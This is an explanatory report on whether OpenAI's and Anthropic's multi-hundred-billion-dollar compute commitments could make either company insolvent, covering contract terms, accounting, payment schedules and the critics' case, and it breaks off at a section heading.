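# Can OpenAI and Anthropic Sustain Their Compute Commitments? The Insolvency Case and the Main Rebuttals

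## How AI companies buy computing power, and what insolvency means

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each promised to buy or lease hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power over the coming years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives Anthropic's total in its title, and Dina's *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (2026) puts OpenAI's at around $665 billion. Neither company's yearly revenue comes close to those sums, and both have reported operating losses. Critics argue that if revenue grows more slowly than the companies planned, one or both could run out of money. Defenders reply that revenue will keep growing, that computing costs will fall relative to revenue, or that investors and suppliers will cover any gap.

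### What the computing power is for

The AI industry calls computing power "compute". It comes mostly from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. AI companies use it for training and inference. Training builds a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal settings. Inference runs the finished model to answer users. Inference costs rise and fall with use, and customers' payments cover them as they arise. Companies pay for training before the new model earns anything.

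Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how compute spending divides between serving customers and research. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The $9.7 billion can't all be compute, because Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) gives the whole company's compute and infrastructure expense for the same six months as $8.9 billion. Researchers' pay probably accounts for some of the difference. Even if all of the $2.4 billion went on compute, serving customers made up only about a quarter of the company's compute expense.

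Most sellers are hyperscalers or neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds are smaller firms that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda.

Buyers sign years ahead because data centres take so long to build. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom's Hidden Payment Schedule* puts the construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre at 24 to 36 months. A data centre of that size draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. A company that waits for customers before signing will lack the capacity to serve them. Anthropic says it has underestimated its needs before. According to Global Data Center Hub, it now reserves buildings early and orders the chips later.

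Booking late is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year deals. A company can commit early to avoid paying this premium or turning customers away, but it then risks paying for chips it doesn't need.

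Suppliers also want long contracts, because they have to borrow to build, and a signed commitment from an AI company helps them get a loan. If the bank doubts that the AI company will pay, a financially stronger company may add a credit guarantee, which is a promise to pay if the AI company does not. The borrower is often a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to raise the debt, own the chips or buildings and lease them out. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes one that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) reports that Broadcom also leases equipment to Anthropic and offers it a line of credit specifically for the rent. This is vendor financing, in which a supplier gives its customer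 money or credit support so that the customer can buy.

### From signature to first payment

A compute commitment is a signed promise to buy or lease computing capacity in the future. Many are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer owes a minimum payment even if it does not use the capacity.

When the buyer signs the contract, it commits to a minimum purchase but may pay little or nothing upfront. The supplier then raises its own money, builds the capacity and hands it over in working blocks. Lawyers call each block a tranche, and a big contract may have many. The buyer starts paying instalments for each block once the supplier delivers it. If the buyer uses less than the minimum, it pays the difference, which the industry calls a true-up.

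According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon include a true-up. Anthropic can end those two contracts, or its contract with Microsoft, only if the supplier seriously breaches the terms and doesn't fix the breach. It can also drop any tranche that Microsoft has not delivered. Weak demand for Claude doesn't allow it to end any of the three. Some other large deals are much easier to end. Zinner reports that either side can end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027.

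In a hypothetical contract, an AI company (the lab) signs with a cloud company in January 2026 for capacity that will take two years to build. The lab promises to pay at least $3 billion a year for four years, starting at delivery in 2028, for a total of at least $12 billion.

| Year | What happens | Cash the lab pays | Promise left at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Lab signs; construction starts | $0 | $12bn |
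| 2027 | Construction continues | $0 | $12bn |
| 2028 | Supplier delivers on 1 January | $3bn | $9bn |
| 2029 | Lab uses the capacity | $3bn | $6bn |
| 2030 | Lab uses the capacity | $3bn | $3bn |
| 2031 | Contract ends in December | $3bn | $0 |

The lab pays nothing on its $12 billion commitment for the first two years, then owes $3 billion in 2028. If it had $1 billion of revenue in 2025 and expected $6 billion by 2028, that payment would be half its expected revenue, which looks manageable. If revenue reached only $4 billion, the payment would be three quarters of it. At $2.5 billion, the payment would exceed the lab's revenue, even though sales had grown to two and a half times their 2025 level. If the lab used only $2 billion of capacity in 2028, it would still owe the remaining $1 billion as a true-up.

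Gradient Flow makes the same point about the real contracts signed in 2025 and 2026, for which much of the cash is due in 2027 and 2028. Slower growth in demand than the buyer assumed when signing is enough to cause trouble, even without a collapse.

### What shows up on a balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a given day, but it leaves out much of what an AI company has promised to pay.

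When a company borrows $1 billion, its balance sheet immediately shows $1 billion more cash and $1 billion more debt. With a purchase commitment, the supplier has not yet delivered the service, so under US accounting rules the buyer generally discloses the commitment in the notes to its accounts and records a liability only as the service arrives. In December 2027, the hypothetical lab's balance sheet would show none of the $12 billion.

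A lease gives a company the use of a particular building or set of machines for a fixed period. It goes onto the balance sheet on the day it starts, at roughly the present value of the future rent. Until then, it appears only in the notes to the accounts. Global Data Center Hub reports that by 30 June 2026 Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, so Anthropic will add those liabilities to its balance sheet in large steps as buildings open. A contract is a lease rather than a cloud service if the customer controls specific equipment, so two contracts for the same number of chips can look quite different in the accounts.

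A spending target is not legally binding. If a chief executive says the company means to spend a trillion dollars on data centres, no supplier can sue for the money and accountants record nothing. Newspapers sometimes add targets to contracts in their totals. Totals that companies publish themselves also need careful reading. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), Anthropic's total includes deals it could still cancel and leaves out others that have no fixed price.

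The gap between recorded debts and spending commitments is clearest at OpenAI. Dina, drawing on reporting by The Information, writes that on 31 March 2026 OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. Its capital spending on its own buildings and equipment was $46 million that quarter. This need not be improper, since accounting rules keep purchase commitments off the balance sheet, but an investor who looked only at OpenAI's debt would miss those commitments.

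### Revenue, losses and cash

Revenue is what a company earns from sales in a period, before any costs. AI companies often announce run-rate revenue instead, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, usually by multiplying the latest month by 12. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12, and adds the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). In July 2026 Anthropic reported a run rate above $65 billion, which Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts to about $5.4 billion a month. Its actual revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion. A run rate matches a year's revenue only if customers keep buying at the same pace.

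Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If the $2.4 billion that Kahn reports was the entire direct cost, Anthropic's gross margin in the first half was about 85%. Training is not a direct cost, so a company can have a high gross margin and still lose money.

An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business, including training, exceed revenue. A net loss also counts everything else, such as interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. The two can differ widely, as they did for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion, operating expenses of $17.5 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion. The figures come from Anthropic's amended S-1, the registration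 document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

Nearly all of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. EconoTimes puts the quarter's charge for changes in the value of these notes and similar instruments at $21.9 billion. For example, an investor might lend a company $100 in return for a note that converts into ten shares, worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $30, the note is worth $300. A company that carries its notes at current value, as Anthropic does, must then record a $200 loss, so Anthropic's net loss grows as its valuation rises. Existing shareholders lose something because the ten shares promised to the investor are now worth more, but no cash leaves the company and it is no closer to missing a bill.

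The operating loss is a better guide to the business, though it also includes costs that use no cash. Anthropic's third-quarter expenses included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Anthropic reported an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion, which excludes those charges and share-based pay. This figure calls for some caution because share-based pay is still a cost to shareholders.

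Cash burn, or negative free cash flow, is the measure closest to solvency. It is the cash a company uses up after operations and capital spending. EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, but its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. After spending $482 million on property and equipment, it had about $3.4 billion of that cash left, so it was not burning cash over those six months. However, free cash flow leaves out part of the payments on some leases, because US rules class that part as repayment of finance, and Anthropic expects to lease more of its compute over time.

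### Two tests of insolvency

A company is insolvent on the cash-flow test when it can't pay its debts as they fall due, and on the balance-sheet test when it owes more than its assets are worth. It can fail one test and pass the other.

A company that is losing money can still pass the cash-flow test if it has the money, or can raise it, when each bill comes due. Nolan reports that on 30 September 2026 Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due over the following twelve months. Anthropic could pay those bills twice over before counting any revenue from customers, although it would still have salaries and other costs to meet. Nearly all of those funds came from investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131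 billion.

A company in that position can lose money for years, as long as investors keep replacing the money it spends. But investors are most willing to do so while growth is strong, and they may well hesitate in the same quarter that disappointing sales leave the company short of cash.

The balance-sheet test is harder to apply to an AI company because most of its value lies in future profits. In October 2026 some investors were weighing a valuation for Anthropic of around $1.5 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026). Hardly any of that would appear as assets in its accounts. A court would look at what the business could be sold for, which in good times is far more than the recorded assets. But that price depends on expected growth, and it could halve in a few months while the minimum payments stayed the same.

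A profitable company can still be insolvent. If the invented lab has revenue of $5 billion in 2028 and spends $3 billion on its compute contract and $1.5 billion on everything else, it makes a profit of $500 million. But if it also has $1 billion in the bank, a $2 billion loan due in June and no lender willing to refinance it, it is insolvent on the cash-flow test.

The profit is also fragile. If revenue drops by a fifth, to $4 billion, the contract still costs $3 billion, and the $500 million profit becomes a $500 million loss. Anthropic faces this risk. Kahn reports that about 80% of its first-half revenue came from business customers who pay by usage, and that many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

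In the United States, a company that can't pay what it owes will often file for Chapter 11, a court process in which it keeps operating while it reorganises its debts and contracts, and may be able to get out of some of them. A company doesn't have to be insolvent to file, and some file while they still have cash because that makes it easier to reorganise.

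## What each company has promised to pay, to whom and when

Anthropic had to disclose its commitments because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November, changing the figures each time. OpenAI has published no prospectus, so outsiders have to piece its total together from announcements, suppliers' accounts and leaked presentations. Readers can therefore easily compare Anthropic's signed contracts with a forecast of OpenAI's spending without noticing the difference.

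### How Anthropic's total reached $900.9 billion

Global Data Center Hub notes that Anthropic's October filing left a blank where the total should have gone. Reporters added up the parts themselves, and because they picked different parts, their published totals ranged from $475 billion to $750 billion.

The lowest figure, from Kahn, was at least $475 billion of cloud purchases. Kahn attributed $389.9 billion of that to Google, Amazon, SpaceX's AI arm and Microsoft, which equals the sum of the October amounts for those four suppliers ($114.5 billion, $110.0 billion, $120.5 billion and $44.9 billion). The other $85 billion or so is probably for Nscale and Lambda, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, listed up to $86 billion for those two, based on a draft of the prospectus that had surfaced a few days earlier.

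Kahn also gave a ceiling of $750 billion, which includes the chip leases. The draft that Parekh broke down had the same ceiling, including up to $150 billion for deals still under negotiation. If both ceilings cover the same items, up to a fifth of the $750 billion was unsigned.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a third count, adding $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027 to between $125 billion and $150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031. Forlini writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion on 31 December 2025. This can't be right, because Global Data Center Hub, working from the same filing, puts Anthropic's fixed purchase commitments at the end of 2025 at $54.6 billion, with another $50.2 billion of leases that hadn't started.

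Six months later, those two figures were $265.6 billion and $321.4 billion, and Anthropic then signed or amended agreements that added about $245 billion. The measures overlap, so their sum would overstate the total, but they show that Anthropic took on most of its commitments in 2026, after its revenue had started to climb steeply.

On 2 November Anthropic disclosed the total it had previously left blank, $895.4 billion. According to Rijo, this covers the purchase commitments and leases in place on 30 September and those signed afterwards, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Most of the increase from the October totals probably comes from counting the cloud contracts and all the leases together. A small part comes from new business, since Google's minimum rose by $6.8 billion between the two filings. The 10 November amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion.

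### When Anthropic has to pay

Under the schedule reported by EconoTimes, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the remaining $449.3 billion is due between 2031 and 2045.

The payments are heaviest in the middle of that period. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's $70.7 billion, as it seems to, Anthropic owes about $381 billion from October 2027 to December 2030, or about $117 billion a year. From 2031 the average drops to about $30 billion a year, although the payments will probably be concentrated in the early 2030s because the largest cloud contracts end between 2033 and 2036. Anthropic will also have signed new contracts by then, so its total payments in the 2030s are likely to be much higher.

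Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, which Sean points out is about the size of the first year's bill. The average annual bill for the following three years is about 1.7 times as large, so Anthropic can pay on schedule only if its revenue keeps rising or investors make up the difference.

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) takes $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028 from the table of obligations in Anthropic's S-1. These figures are smaller than the total because the table excludes leases that haven't started and deals that Anthropic signed after the end of the quarter, which together are a large part of it.

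### Anthropic's four largest cloud suppliers

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5bn | Only if Google commits a serious breach |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0bn | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7bn | If Microsoft commits a serious breach, or for blocks it hasn't delivered |
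| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | May 2026 to 2029 | $37bn at the full rate | 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |

The first three amounts are minimums and total $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion. Sean's averages add up to about $34 billion a year. The minimums were still rising while Anthropic prepared to go public. Parekh's breakdown of the draft had $111 billion for Google and $31 billion for Microsoft. The amended filing two weeks later had $121.3 billion for Google and $44.9 billion for Microsoft.

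Google could receive far more than its minimum. Sean reports that Anthropic also expects to use another $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, from 2028 to 2031. This is presumably the $150 billion that was under negotiation in the draft. Anthropic left this expected spending out of its table of obligations.

SpaceX is the most expensive supplier per year, as its full rate is higher than the average for the other three combined. Its terms have also changed the most. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the original terms, under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

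By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had amended their compute agreement. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, when SpaceX should have delivered all of the capacity. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two versions and finds that the 90-day termination clause remains, but the companies must wait longer to use it. Under the June terms, either side could have left by early November 2026. There are now two agreements, and the earliest exit dates are early April 2027 for one and the end of May 2027 for the other.

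Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short notice period, and the company told the US securities regulator that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers if Anthropic left. The clause lets Anthropic drop its most expensive compute if demand weakens, but it also lets SpaceX take the chips back if somebody offers more for them, perhaps when Anthropic badly needs them.

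SpaceX's third-quarter accounts show that one unnamed customer paid about $5.03 billion, and Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic. Anthropic spent a similar amount, $5.0 billion, on short-term compute in the same quarter, but Cape Fear Advisors notes that neither company connects the two figures in its filing.

### Neoclouds, leased chips and power

Anthropic has also signed with several smaller suppliers, and many of these deals depend on the supplier raising money or finding a building. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility. Nscale has only promised its best efforts to obtain financing. A commitment involving the chipmaker AMD depends on the two sides agreeing on prices, financing and capacity.

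Under these conditions, Anthropic won't owe money for capacity that never arrives. If Lambda can't get its building, Anthropic avoids paying up to $34.9 billion but has to find computing power elsewhere to serve its customers, possibly at short-term prices.

Sources other than the S-1 describe some smaller deals. Cape Fear Advisors lists a CoreWeave contract reportedly worth $6.8 billion and a 20-year lease of a Kentucky campus from the data-centre company TeraWulf, which plans to deliver the campus in late 2027 and early 2028. Forkast adds a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta Infra in Norway.

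Chip rent is another large part of the total. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, Anthropic leases chips itself and puts them in buildings that partners run. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases, excluding interest. The draft prospectus listed more than $160 billion for Google-designed chips supplied through Broadcom. Interest may explain much of the gap.

The longest contracts are for power. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre agreements run for 20 years, which is probably why the schedule stretches to 2045. These agreements have take-or-pay minimums and payments that rise every year. Global Data Center Hub points out that the chip leases run for only five years, so a power contract will outlast several generations of chips. Anthropic also pays for the fuel at some planned gas-fired sites, with no cap on the cost, so the total could exceed $900.9 billion.

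### How much of Anthropic's total is binding

Anthropic disclosed in its 2 November amendment that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion comes from deals that it or the supplier can still end, or that depend on conditions such as the supplier getting financing or a permit. The remaining $682 billion or so, 76% of the total, is not subject to such termination rights or conditions.

Very little of the conditional money falls due soon. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the first 12 months, of which only $4.3 billion was conditional. So if a slowdown hit during those months, Anthropic would still owe almost all of the bill, provided its suppliers delivered on time.

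The binding part may be smaller than $682 billion because Anthropic can leave its SpaceX contract by giving notice. If Anthropic stayed after the last exit date in May 2027, it would owe SpaceX about $12 billion for the following four months. That is more than the $4.3 billion of conditional payments due by the end of September 2027, so the conditional group doesn't seem to include SpaceX. By the end of May 2027 Anthropic will have paid SpaceX at most about $32 billion, which leaves at least $88 billion that it could avoid. If the $895.4 billion includes all of that, the binding part is closer to $590 billion.

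Even the binding payments start only on delivery, so if a supplier delivers a year late, the payments also start about a year late. For the same reason, Google, Amazon and Microsoft can't yet count the $276.2 billion in their contracts as money received.

### What OpenAI has signed

OpenAI's four largest known cloud contracts are with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave.

The biggest contract is OpenAI's with Oracle. In September 2025 OpenAI said it was worth more than $300 billion over five years, for up to 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and The Wall Street Journal reported that payments would start in 2027. Spread evenly, that is more than $60 billion a year. OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026 is roughly $36 billion, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

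When OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their partnership in October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The companies gave no yearly schedule. Cape Fear Advisors, citing OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs that year already went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders.

Amazon and OpenAI signed a seven-year contract worth $38 billion in November 2025. In February 2026 they added $100 billion over eight years, as part of a deal in which Amazon also agreed to invest in OpenAI. CoreWeave signed three agreements with OpenAI during 2025, worth up to $11.9 billion, $4 billion and $6.5 billion.

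Together the four come to about $710 billion as announced, including capacity that OpenAI has already used and paid for. The total excludes smaller contracts, such as one with the chip maker Cerebras that was worth more than $10 billion when announced in January 2026. OpenAI and its partners have since changed or dropped some projects, including a planned expansion with Oracle in Texas, and outsiders cannot tell exactly how this affects the amounts.

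### Why OpenAI's totals disagree

The largest figure in circulation is $1.4 trillion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used it in late 2025 and called it "commitments" over the next eight years. It was mostly a construction plan, an estimate of the full cost of about 30 gigawatts of data centres, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. It included the contracts above, but also looser arrangements. Nvidia's deal for 10 gigawatts was a letter of intent and Broadcom's for another 10 was a term sheet, meaning that the companies had agreed the outline but still had to write the contract.

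In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it was targeting around $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030, much less than the $1.4 trillion. According to Stan, the company presented this as a moderation. But the two numbers cover different periods. If the target covers 2026 to 2030, it averages $120 billion a year, compared with $175 billion a year for the $1.4 trillion. The annual average is therefore about a third lower, while the total is more than half lower.

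The $600 billion target was then confused with a figure for contracts. Bisnow's *OpenAI's Slowing Growth Triggers Wall Street Data Center Jitters*, relaying April 2026 reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI had more than $600 billion in future spending commitments. The two numbers happen to be close, but they cover different things. Amazon's contract, for example, runs several years past 2030, and a spending target would also include compute that OpenAI hasn't ordered yet. Dina's total of around $665 billion is in the same range.

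The next figure, $856 billion, comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal. It is also a plan, projecting spending on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. It is 43% higher than the February target, but Stan warns that the February figure covered only compute, so the wider category may explain part of the difference. The audience may also have mattered, since OpenAI gave the lower number to investors who were worried about its spending and the higher one to a potential partner who might have liked to see big plans.

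Even allowing for that, the July projection averages about $171 billion a year, almost the same pace as the $1.4 trillion over eight years that OpenAI seemed to have abandoned in February.

The latest figure, reported in December 2026, is roughly $750 billion, about $40 billion above the sum of the four large contracts and more than $100 billion below the July projection. It looks more like a total of signed contracts than a spending plan, since a few smaller contracts would account for the extra $40 billion. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown that would confirm this.

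Contracts matter more than plans for solvency. OpenAI would need a supplier's agreement, a breach or a court to get out of most contracts, so the best estimate of what it has promised is about $700 billion to $750 billion, less whatever it has already paid.

### How much of OpenAI's total is binding

Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon haven't published the contract terms under which OpenAI can leave, and OpenAI has no public figure equivalent to Anthropic's $213.8 billion. But the suppliers' accounts give some indirect evidence.

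US accounting rules require a supplier to report how much signed business it still has to deliver, generally leaving out anything the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty. In January 2026 Microsoft reported about $625 billion of such business and said that roughly 45% of it, or about $280 billion, came from OpenAI. That is enough to cover all of the new $250 billion contract. Oracle's figure rose by about $317 billion in the quarter when it reached its agreement with OpenAI, although other customers account for some of the increase.

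Most of OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Microsoft appear to be firm, at least in the view of the suppliers and their auditors. CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus describes its customer contracts as mostly take-or-pay, which suggests that OpenAI's much smaller commitment to CoreWeave is firm too. The evidence on Amazon is weaker. OpenAI has no publicly known contract that it can end as easily as Anthropic can end its agreements with SpaceX.

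### The two companies side by side

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the figures | Its S-1 and amendments | Announcements, suppliers' accounts and press reports |
| Latest total | $900.9bn (10 November 2026) | Roughly $750bn (reported in December 2026); the four largest contracts come to about $710bn as announced |
| Further plans | $125bn to $150bn of Google chip capacity, 2028 to 2031 | $856bn of spending on compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030, which overlaps with the contracts |
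| Due by 30 September 2027 | $70.7bn | No public figure |
| Due by the end of 2030 | $451.6bn | No public figure |
| Last payments | 2045 | 2034 or later |
| Largest suppliers | Google $121.3bn, SpaceX up to $120.5bn, Amazon $110.0bn, Microsoft $44.9bn, plus $125.2bn of rent on chips | Oracle $300bn, Microsoft $250bn, Amazon $138bn, CoreWeave up to $22.4bn |
| Binding part | About $590bn to $682bn of the $895.4bn total | No public figure; probably most of the Oracle and Microsoft contracts |
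| Easiest known exit | SpaceX, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | None public |

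## The case that the commitments could bankrupt them

People who think these contracts could ruin OpenAI or Anthropic argue that it would be enough for bills to grow faster than sales for a year or two and for investors to decline to cover the difference. That could happen even if AI is useful and popular. Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, had called OpenAI unsustainable before he detailed its bills and funding in April 2025, and he has since extended the case to Anthropic. Some financial analysts and a few people inside the two companies have made narrower versions of the argument.

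Put in order, the argument has six steps:

1. The companies must pay for most of the computing power they have ordered, whether or not they use it.
2. Their customers can cut spending at short notice.
3. What the companies earn from customers doesn't yet cover the payments and their other costs.
4. The payments rise steeply from 2027.
5. Investors or lenders therefore have to cover the gap.
6. Investors and lenders pull back when growth slows.

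If growth then slows, the company loses revenue and funding at about the same time, while its compute bill stays the same. Once its cash runs out, it is insolvent on the cash-flow test.

The first five steps show only that the company needs a lot of outside money. Young companies often need it, and many get it. The argument depends most on the claim that investors will pull back, because that is what would leave the company unable to pay. Supporters also assume, sometimes without saying so, that growth will slow enough to matter and that suppliers will insist on full payment when it does.

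### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Zitron writes that the commitments "need to be paid even if that demand doesn't exist". This seems broadly right for OpenAI, which has no publicly known contract that it can leave easily. It is too strong for Anthropic, which can end its SpaceX agreements by giving notice and has another $213.8 billion of commitments that are conditional or open to termination. Cape Fear Advisors places $209.5 billion of that after September 2027, so this flexibility could matter in the heaviest years. But many of the conditions concern the supplier's financing, buildings or permits, so they don't help Anthropic if the data centre opens on time but its customers have left.

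Anthropic is also trying to get long-term commitments from its customers. Kahn reports that it offers cheaper rates to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver, equal to about 4% of its $265.6 billion in fixed purchase commitments to suppliers.

OpenAI has published no comparable figure. It had 50 million paying subscribers in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*, and most can presumably cancel in any month.

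Zitron's evidence that business customers will cut back comes largely from Uber. Its chief technology officer said in April that the company had used up a year's budget for tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill by, in four months. In May its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect that spending with useful new features. Zitron concludes that most token spending is experimental and that customers will soon reach the limit of what they will spend. One company's complaint is weak evidence for that conclusion. Uber also ran out early because its engineers wanted far more AI than it had planned for, which suggests that demand will keep growing, at least for a while.

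### When the bills arrive

OpenAI spends far more than it earns. Zitron cites The Information's report that its adjusted operating margin was minus 122% in the first quarter of 2026, which means it spent about $2.22 for every dollar of revenue. In 2024 it spent about $2.25, so its costs grew almost as fast as its sales. According to *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University policy paper, OpenAI's own forecasts imply negative cash flow until 2030.

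Anthropic fits the argument less well. Its operations brought in cash in the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz calls it profitable. Zitron dismisses an earlier claim of a profitable quarter as the result of discounted bills. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, gave a more careful warning in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. He estimated Anthropic's margins at 44% and thought they had to reach 70% to justify its expected share price. If he meant gross margin, his estimate is out of date, since the figures in the S-1 imply something closer to 85%. He also wanted to see free cash flow left over after Anthropic pays for the next generation of compute. That is still a concern, because its compute bill for the 12 months to September 2027 is about as large as its current annual revenue.

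The best-known account of the timing compares compute contracts to American mortgages sold with low introductory rates before the 2008 financial crisis. AI companies look financially healthy until their data centres open, just as borrowers did until the low rate ended. Gradient Flow summarises an essay making this comparison, apparently the one that JRT Studio's *Thoughts On The AI Reset Wall* credits to a writer called Groundbreaker.

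The essay estimates that OpenAI's compute bill will jump from $37 billion in 2026 to $132 billion in 2027, more than twice the revenue OpenAI plans for that year. OpenAI earned about $13 billion in 2025, so its revenue would have to grow by about 217% a year for two years to match the bill. From 2026 to 2030, the essay estimates that revenue would leave about $375 billion of compute costs uncovered, and that OpenAI would need $400 billion to $500 billion of outside funding once the rest of the business is included.

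These numbers are guesses, because OpenAI hasn't published a payment schedule. JRT Studio calls them hazy. The starting point looks low, because Zitron reports that OpenAI executive Greg Brockman put 2026 compute spending at around $50 billion. The date of the jump is also uncertain. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz assumes OpenAI will pay Oracle $25 billion in 2027 and $60 billion a year from 2028 to 2031. In his estimates, OpenAI's total spending more than doubles in 2028, a year later than in Groundbreaker's. That would give OpenAI another year to grow, and construction delays could give it more time.

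Anthropic's rise is smaller and better documented, to an average of about $117 billion a year from late 2027.

Zitron's much larger figure, $852 billion by the end of 2030, seems to be OpenAI's total spending, part of which customers will pay for. He writes that OpenAI plans to "burn" that sum, but elsewhere in the same essay he says it has to "make or raise" it. He also lists OpenAI's September 2025 revenue projections, which total $505 billion for 2027 to 2030. Subtracting that and the roughly $36 billion expected for 2026 leaves about $310 billion to raise from investors and lenders, still more than twice what OpenAI raised in its record funding round in March 2026.

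### Would investors pull back?

Investors can turn nervous quickly. In late April 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its growth targets. That week Oracle's shares fell 7.7% in a day and CoreWeave's 7.4%, and shares of SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell almost 10%. In July, after a broader fall in share prices, Fortune (2026) reported that Wall Street had become less eager to lend for AI. The report covered hyperscalers, which, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, have large profits to borrow against.

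Rolfes adds a reason to expect several sources of money to weaken together. In Morningstar's *Ahead of IPOs, AI giants keep making circular deals*, he points out that the cloud companies investing in OpenAI also collect its compute payments. If OpenAI's revenue disappoints, he says, "they get paid first". A slowdown would reduce the value of their shares in OpenAI and cast doubt on the payments they expect from it, just when OpenAI needed them to invest more. But the cloud companies also have a strong reason to keep OpenAI in business.

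OpenAI's announced contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon total $688 billion, so Rolfes's figure of more than $1.15 trillion for its obligations to the three is too high. His figure matches Tunguz's total for all of OpenAI's hardware and cloud deals, which includes a chip programme with Broadcom that had only reached the term-sheet stage.

The best evidence against a sudden retreat by investors is OpenAI's March 2026 funding round. The company raised $122 billion, although the Journal later reported that it had missed several monthly revenue targets early that year. Investors presumably saw its figures and invested anyway. But OpenAI was still growing fast, so missing ambitious targets was only a mild disappointment. Nobody has yet seen what investors would do if OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue stopped growing for several quarters.

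### Warnings from inside the companies

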